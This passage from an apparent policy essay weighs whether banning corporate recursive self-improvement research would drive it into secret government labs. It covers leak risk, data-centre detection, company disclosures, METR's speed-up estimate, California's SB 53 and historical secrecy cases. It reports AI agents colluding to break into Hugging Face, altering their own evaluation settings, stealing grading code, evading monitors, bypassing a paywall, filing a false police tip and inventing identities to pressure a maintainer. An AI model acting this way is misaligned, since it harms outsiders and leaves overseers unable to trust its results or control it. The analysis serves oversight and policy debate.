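Automation reduces the number of people who could leak a secret programme. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's work, 20 researchers could in the best case do what 200 do now. At the highest leak rate in Grimes's model, the chance that staff would expose the programme within ten years would fall from 38% to about 5%. Each of the 20 would know much more about the programme than most Manhattan Project workers knew about the bomb, so one defector could reveal nearly everything. But security officers can watch 20 people far more closely than 200.

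A large site would still need electricians, guards, and people to replace broken chips, and any of them might report it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes this point about an illegal network of many small sites, all of which technicians would have to visit. Technicians may not know what the chips are computing, so they could more easily reveal that a programme exists than that it is dangerous. This is a serious limitation for the displacement argument, because researchers are the people most likely to recognise that an experiment is going wrong.

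Scher expects secret data centres to become the hardest part of verification once AI can do the research. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, so investigators can look for either. With AI doing the research, a project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Barnett adds that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that already had such a model could therefore start automated research at a site too small for a satellite to detect.

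It is less clear how far a secret programme would get. A small cluster running a clever model might achieve a lot if progress depends mainly on good ideas. But if progress depends mainly on large experiments, an automated laboratory would still need tens of thousands of chips, so removing the researchers would do little to conceal it. Scher notes that studies disagree about how much computing power limits frontier research, and that the answer is not publicly established. This is probably the most important unknown in judging whether a hidden RSI programme could also be fast.

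AI will also help investigators. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely accessible, but will also flood agencies with noise and disinformation. The article concludes that human sources will become more important. Automated laboratories, however, employ fewer insiders who could become sources.

### Rival governments and a government's own citizens

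A rival government and the public in the laboratory's own country would look for different things, so one could easily detect a programme that the other missed.

Rival governments have strong reason to watch one another's AI development, and they can use satellites, intercepted messages and spies to do it. Barnett and Scher think governments can probably see a good deal of this work while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, although this could change. The United States may be especially easy to watch. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a report that circulated in the Trump White House and found all the new American AI data centres open to Chinese spying. A state laboratory of the kind Aschenbrenner wanted would fix some of those weaknesses, but it would also make American progress harder for China to judge, and China might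 then assume the worst.

Citizens have to rely on publicly available sources, but these can be surprisingly good for finding buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with news reports and satellite images, then adds permits and company disclosures. In 2021 private researchers used commercial satellite images to find fields of new missile silos in the Chinese desert. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* points out that private organisations, rather than the Chinese or US government, therefore decided when the world would find out. The researchers were working outside China, and a Chinese citizen who published the same images from inside the country would have taken a much greater risk. People abroad may therefore learn about a secret site when those living near it do not.

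Citizens are much less able to find out what happens inside a building. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave people "in the dark about who uses it", because the contracts are sometimes secret. An American RSI programme might not need a hidden data centre. It could run in the facilities that Amazon has publicly announced for classified government work, which will be visible in satellite photographs. Chinese intelligence might discover what the chips were being used for by recruiting someone inside. An American voter could know the building's address and electricity consumption but still have no way to tell whether it was being used to sort intelligence reports or to train the next model.

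## What the public learns from company research

Some information about company research gets out through customers, investors, departing staff and outside evaluators, although the public can't see what the chips in a commercial data centre are computing any more than it can in a classified one. The displacement argument assumes that this information includes *early warning signals*, meaning public evidence of a dangerous capability or behaviour that arrives in time for someone to act on it, and that a secret laboratory would produce far fewer of them.

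### How information leaves a company

Much of what the public knows about AI self-improvement research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic published figures showing that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" took off on social media after that report. Anthropic therefore helped to start the public debate about whether to ban such research.

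When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long document on what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what safeguards it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at 1.5 times or more, six weeks before METR's much more widely noticed estimate. But a system card comes out with the model, so there is usually no card while a company is using a model only internally.

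How independent outside evaluators are depends on their arrangement with the company. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, but also had ten working days to test the model. METR drafted the summary for the system card, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. METR had more freedom when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument, published that criticism, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

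Customers can test a released model in ways its developer never thought of. Such testing apparently led to the Commerce Department's letter in June that took two Anthropic models offline. But customers see only the models on sale. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

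Employees can speak out, usually after they leave. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In October 2026 two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired gave their account on a new podcast, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). Former employees can describe a company's culture and intentions, but confidentiality agreements usually prevent them from revealing its technical secrets.

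Investors are a newer audience for company disclosures. Before listing on the stock market, Anthropic had to file a description of its business and risks with the US securities regulator. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the filing's warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Misleading investors is illegal, so this warning is harder to dismiss as marketing. Willison (2026) found previously unreleased details about the company's computing in its video for investors.

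### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

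A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but the law requires no public report if the model stays inside the company. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines four kinds:

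- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

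These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary. The act also protects employees who work on catastrophic safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 therefore gives the public a description of a company's rules for internal deployment, but only officials see the findings. A competent office could make good use of them, but outsiders can't check whether it has. The act would also do little about a government laboratory, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

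### From METR's estimate to a street protest

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models is a good test of whether a public warning has any effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

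On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

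METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Outsiders could still use the headline figure. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it, and total progress doubles while computing grows as before, algorithms must supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 0.5, so they have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.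 Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally. Outsiders had good reason to distrust such reports. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted an earlier survey in which staff estimated a fourfold gain from the first Mythos model. An outside researcher estimated 1.6 times, and METR had separately found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's access to internal data gave outsiders a better reason to believe in a large speed-up, although Cotra's exact figure depends on a very simple model.

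The best-documented consequence came on 10 November, when the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that "the single biggest source" of influence on them was the METR report. They had been forecasting when AI would become so good at research that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance before 2029. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's figures implied. After the report, they all thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

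The link to Representative Greg Casar is weaker. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published, but doesn't claim that one led to the other. The timing suggests a connection, particularly since the bill he had introduced in September mentioned recursive self-improvement only once. But other events could also have prompted him. His party had just won the midterm elections, Anthropic's warning to investors had come out the same week, and another member of Congress had already taken up the idea. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported on 29 September that Representative Ro Khanna would propose a temporary ban.

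There is even less reason to credit METR with the protest on 19 November. More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Malen (2026), in *Photos*, reports that they chanted for a ban on RSI. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), their worries ranged from an AI bubble to companies doing their own research with models they can't control. The second worry is close to METR's subject. Some protesters may well have read about the estimate, because the Associated Press covered it the day it came out, in a story Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But the share sale gave them an obvious reason to choose that day, and one protester, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in protest in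 September.

No law had changed by the start of December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that American AI legislation had largely stalled, though the new Congress might revive it in January. The same day, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed rules for all frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Other critics thought the rules would still allow dangerous progress, and *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Casar and Sanders were still pressing for their own bill.

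A public estimate of how fast AI research is going changed what expert forecasters believed within five days and may have encouraged one legislator, but it changed no policy in its first four weeks. Legislatures rarely move that fast, so this is only weak evidence that they never will respond. It does suggest that early warning would be of little use if a dangerous step were only weeks away. The Commerce Department did react quickly to the weak safeguards on Anthropic's models, and California sued OpenAI over a break-in by its agents. In both cases officials had a specific fault to point to and a law they could at least try to use, which a statistical estimate doesn't provide.

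### What the companies held back

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bottlenecks determine whether a doubling of speed will soon become a quadrupling. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

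Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders could have used that check to test whether the company devoted as much computing to safety as its statements imply.

In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a much more comfortable impression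 than the private version.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's voluntary safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. The company meets the threshold when its progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic's research has now crossed it. METR's view became public on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later. If the rate of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it would have made in about seven months at the old rate.

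People who fear recursive self-improvement have reason to take Anthropic's worry about helping other developers seriously, because a public explanation of what makes automated research work would also show those developers how to do it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

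Incidents have also reached the public late. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had been using a German wiki before disclosing it. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so the direct harm was small. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described the case in October, along with others in which Claude had worked round a restriction on a real website instead of stopping. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

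The two-month delay seems to have occurred partly because the company hadn't noticed the behaviour. Developers will probably miss more such behaviour as agents do more of the work. A government laboratory would have the same difficulty, with fewer outsiders to point out what it had overlooked.

### The case against private secrecy

In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues on how to govern AI models that companies use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that most safety rules come too late, because they take effect when a company releases a model, and developers use their best models internally, including for AI research, before then. Until now outsiders could roughly follow AI progress because it required more staff, more money and a stream of new products. Automated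 research could make these signs less reliable, since a company whose models do the research can speed up without hiring anyone or releasing anything.

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. A misaligned model that works on its own successors could pass on its aims or weaken the company's controls, until people could no longer correct it. Or the company could keep control of its models and gain enormous power without the public or the government noticing. They recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control which people and systems may use a model, and share certain information with governments. These measures are closer to SB 53's confidential reports than to open research, since they don't require companies to make everything public.

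Kokotajlo published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* the same month. Like Apollo, he worried about loss of control and concentrated power. His safety argument was close to Bostrom's, and he proposed that companies publish their safety reasoning so that many more experts could look for mistakes. He also argued that secrecy would let a handful of executives, perhaps with a few officials, decide how to use the most powerful technology in the world before anyone else knew it existed. Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball had already proposed in Time magazine in 2024 that companies disclose important new capabilities, even in unreleased models.

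Both arguments support the displacement argument's premise that secrecy is dangerous. But both are warnings about private companies, so they also weaken that argument's contrast between companies and the state. The more a company hides, the less moving its work to a classified laboratory adds to the danger. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *k*, the danger of secret work relative to company work, which makes a company ban look better.

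Evidence from 2026 suggests that companies were less secretive than Stix and Kokotajlo had feared. Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of how much research their models were doing, and outsiders learned of an acceleration that was hardly visible in the released models. But the companies could stop publishing these measures at any time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known incident of 2026 was harder to keep private because it affected another company. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which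 would help them get a better result, rather than to steal the answers.

The public learned of the break-in partly because the victim was an organisation outside OpenAI, which could examine its own systems and had no duty to protect OpenAI's reputation. The reasons for the attack were harder to find because they lay in the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, which could be studied only with OpenAI's cooperation. The public understands the cause because an outside evaluator had access to those records.

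According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents later built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. There was no outside victim to notice it, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. For research on self-improvement, this may be the more worrying of the two events, because an agent that can alter its own evaluations can make a failed safety test look like a success.

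Bot Mutiny also lists smaller cases. In one, which Axios reported and Anthropic confirmed, Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. In another, a model invented identities to put pressure on a real software maintainer during a British government test. Behaviour that affects outsiders can become public without the developer's help. A classified laboratory would probably cut its research network off from the internet, which would prevent much of this behaviour but also leave no outsiders to notice if something went wrong.

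It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, so the most likely ground for requiring a report is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. They did get around their isolation, but lawyers could dispute whether this was deception, whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and whether the evaluation was meant to provoke it. The false police tip almost certainly falls outside the law's definition of an incident. An incident law that mainly covers death and catastrophe misses many of the smaller failures that could give the earliest warning.

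California used other laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If a classified federal laboratory had caused the break-in, California would have found it much harder to sue, because the federal government generally can't be sued without its consent and can often keep secret evidence out of court.

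The public found out about several of these problems within a few months:

| What happened | When | When the public had an account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | August at the latest |
| Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | October |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps | On and before 21 July | 22 October |
| Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its warning threshold | By 15 July | 5 November |

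The secret state programmes described earlier were first reported after a median of about five years. This comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than it should, because the table can't include an incident from July that was still secret in December. It also compares single events with whole programmes. Still, the difference between months and years is large. Whether a few months is early enough depends on the speed of the research, which METR estimated had roughly doubled.

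### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have responded to complaints about secrecy mainly by giving independent evaluators access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

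OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Apollo, which had warned about closed-door AI development nineteen months earlier, now had permission to assess some of it.

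Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right. METR's staff can publish their findings, which bank examiners normally have to keep confidential. But a bank examiner works for the state, can demand documents and can start a process that ends in fines or the loss of a licence, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had turned down a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

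Outside researchers' access can still lead to changes before the public hears anything. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for ways that OpenAI's internal agents could avoid its monitoring, and found several. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this. The two organisations also found that, when their tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by practising tasks. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

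These arrangements make company research easier to judge from outside than it was in 2025, but they are new, they cover only two companies, and no law guarantees them. According to Stanton, Amodei himself warned in his November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A ban that ended the companies' automated research would also end this outside access. Supporters of a ban could reply that the companies would then need less scrutiny.

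### What would remain in a classified programme

A classified laboratory would lose some of these channels completely and keep restricted versions of others:

| Company research | Classified state research |
|---|---|
| System cards and published papers | Occasional papers that the agency has cleared |
| Customers who test the product | None, unless the state releases a model |
| Filings for investors | Budget documents, often in a classified annex |
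| Evaluators who can publish | Cleared reviewers who report to the agency or Congress |
| Staff who talk to journalists | Staff who can lawfully take secrets only to an inspector general or other authorised recipients |
| Reports to California under SB 53 | Reports to congressional committees |
| Incidents that affect outsiders | The same incidents, if the victim can tell who was responsible |

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside federal agencies. They have cleared staff and can demand documents the public will never see. In that respect they could learn more than METR, which had limited access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. But few have staff who could judge whether a training run is safe, and they are not fully independent. The Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general on national security grounds,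 although the inspector general must then notify Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. In August 2019 an employee complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, didn't pass it on within the seven days. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed. They received it in late September, about six weeks after it was made, largely because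 its existence had become public. If a similar complaint concerned a covert AI laboratory, officials would have a much stronger reason to keep any dispute over it secret.

The committees can question officials, refuse money and write new laws, which no company evaluator can do. But they depend on what the agency tells them and on whether they understand it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's secret surveillance programme. The rules barred him from consulting his staff, and he wrote to Vice-President Cheney that, as "neither a technician nor an attorney", he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. The public learned of his objection more than two years later, after the New York Times had exposed the programme. A legislator briefed on an automated AI laboratory under the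 same rules would probably be in a worse position, because the subject is harder.

The public can follow the oversight of some classified work. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The Board keeps resident inspectors at Los Alamos and other sites, and it publishes regular reports that describe safety problems without revealing weapon designs. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations. The Board can't order a site to close, and the Energy Department has at times tried to restrict its access.

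The Board's inspectors are much like the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in, except that a statute gives the inspectors their right of access. Congress could create a similar board for a classified AI laboratory, with enough specialists to understand the research and a duty to publish what it safely could. This would be much harder for a covert programme, because the board's first public report would reveal that the laboratory existed.

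## Whether outside scrutiny makes dangerous research safer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board because it believed outsiders would catch hazards the Energy Department had overlooked. Automated AI research is too new to test that belief, but cryptography and nuclear engineering have much longer records. In both fields, secret and open groups worked on the same problems for decades, and enough of the secret work has since become public to compare the two.

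### Secret ciphers and their critics

In April 1993 the US government offered the public strong encryption that police could decrypt. The NSA's Clipper chip would scramble phone calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack, and two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Before a call, a chip had to send a 128-bit field containing its serial number (32 bits), an encrypted copy of the key for that call (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). Police who intercepted the field could use it to decrypt the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum, which was meant to stop people from using the cipher while preventing police from decrypting their calls.

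Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round this in 1994 without knowing how Skipjack or the checksum worked. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer that feeds random fields to a chip will find one that passes after about 65,000 tries on average. The other chip accepts the forged field, but the police can't use it. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA had lent him the device and agreed that he could publish his results.

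The designers had either missed the weakness or accepted it. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the system still met its basic design objective. Clipper disappeared within a few years, but Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because it needed special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. So although an outsider found the flaw quickly, the discovery may have made little difference.

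Skipjack itself got two reviews, one secret and one public. In 1993 NIST invited eleven outside experts to examine the classified design, and five accepted. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that there was "no significant risk" that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut. They had about five weeks, which they admitted was too short for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they focused on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They left the rest of the system, including the part where Blaze found his flaw, for a later report.

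The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues dated their first notes the next day, after several hours of work (*Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). They soon found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, simple steps that combine two strings of bits, let them break it in seconds on a personal computer. In 1999, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues concluded that the design did not have a large margin of safety (*Initial Observations on Skipjack*). A later attack reached 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key and did not break the full cipher (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, 2005).

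The secret panel's main verdict therefore survived, but the panel had not indicated how thin the margin was. The difference was due partly to time and partly to who could take part, since the government had barred foreign nationals from seeing the design and most of the people who found these attacks worked in Israel. Publishing Skipjack also benefited cryptography more broadly, because their method improved the best known attacks on two unrelated ciphers.

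### A warning that went unheeded

In June 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC, a method supplied by the NSA for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. From its hidden internal state, a number *s*, it outputs most of the point *sQ* and uses *sP* to set its next state. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from the output, multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and so predict all later output. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough to do this.

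Several insiders had seen the danger before the standard came out. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes an exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. A colleague replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing it and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. Two researchers at the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005. The attack became public only in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented it at a conference.

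NIST declined to withdraw Dual_EC, saying it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. Cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after such a warning, but dozens of commercial software libraries still included it in September 2013, when newspapers working from Snowden's documents reported that the NSA had planted the weakness. RSA Security had made Dual_EC the default in one product, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. NIST removed Dual_EC from its recommendations in 2014.

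The 2007 warning was public, correct and easy for experts to check, yet it produced no result until a leak six years later. Much of the delay arose because the people who could act on the warning relied on advice from the NSA, which wanted the weakness to stay.

### When the secret experts knew better

Secret knowledge has also made a public standard stronger. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and many others used for decades. By 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that can reveal a cipher's key by encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looking for patterns in how the results differ. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how he and his colleagues chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. They published the cipher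 but, after discussions with the NSA, kept their reasons for the design secret. Publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the method independently in the late 1980s. It needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break DES, which made it impractical. DES users had therefore been protected for some fifteen years from an attack the public didn't know about. The Japanese company NTT, whose designers didn't know the secret, published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and outsiders broke versions of it with related methods.

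The secrecy also made people suspect, wrongly, that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the tables. The cipher did have a different weakness, its short key. According to an encyclopedia entry in SolarSPELL, an educational library, the NSA tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman correctly argued in public in 1977 that 56 bits was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Whether secret expertise protects the public depends a good deal on what the experts' employer wants. The NSA's experts strengthened the cipher against an attack that anyone might discover, but weakened it against one that only a rich organisation could then afford.

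### Three Soviet accidents

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals after its cooling system failed. Window on Eurasia (2025) ranks it as the third-largest nuclear accident, after Chernobyl and Fukushima. The authorities evacuated about 1,100 villagers within roughly ten days without telling them why. Nearly 10,000 others stayed on contaminated land for eight months to almost two years.

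There is little evidence that secrecy caused the cooling to fail, but it clearly kept engineers in other countries who stored similar waste from learning from the explosion for roughly twenty years. The CIA knew of an accident by about 1960 and didn't publicise it. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Philip Taubman reported in the New York Times in 1986 that the Soviet government had still not acknowledged it.

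Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a fire broke out at Windscale, in a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs. Both plants did secret military work, but the British government, unlike the Soviet one, announced its accident and within days banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then suppressed the full technical report, partly because he feared it would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets, and it stayed closed until 1988.

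In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, heard that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started the machinery without it. An open factory could make the same mistake, but secrecy made the response worse. Officials blamed contaminated meat, so health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens. Inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, and some victims fell ill about six weeks after the release. Prompt antibiotics for everyone downwind could probably have saved many of them, but the people organising the response didn't know the spores had spread through the air.

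Soviet officials told the same story abroad, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible in the 1980s. After President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson, an independent expert, had needed access to the city and the survivors to reach the right answer.

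### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design first built at full size near Leningrad. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons owned the Leningrad plant, while an ordinary power ministry ran Chernobyl. On 30 November 1975 an operator at Leningrad disconnected the wrong turbine and the reactor shut down. To restore power quickly, his shift broke the rules by withdrawing nearly all the control rods. Part of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst and radioactivity escaped.

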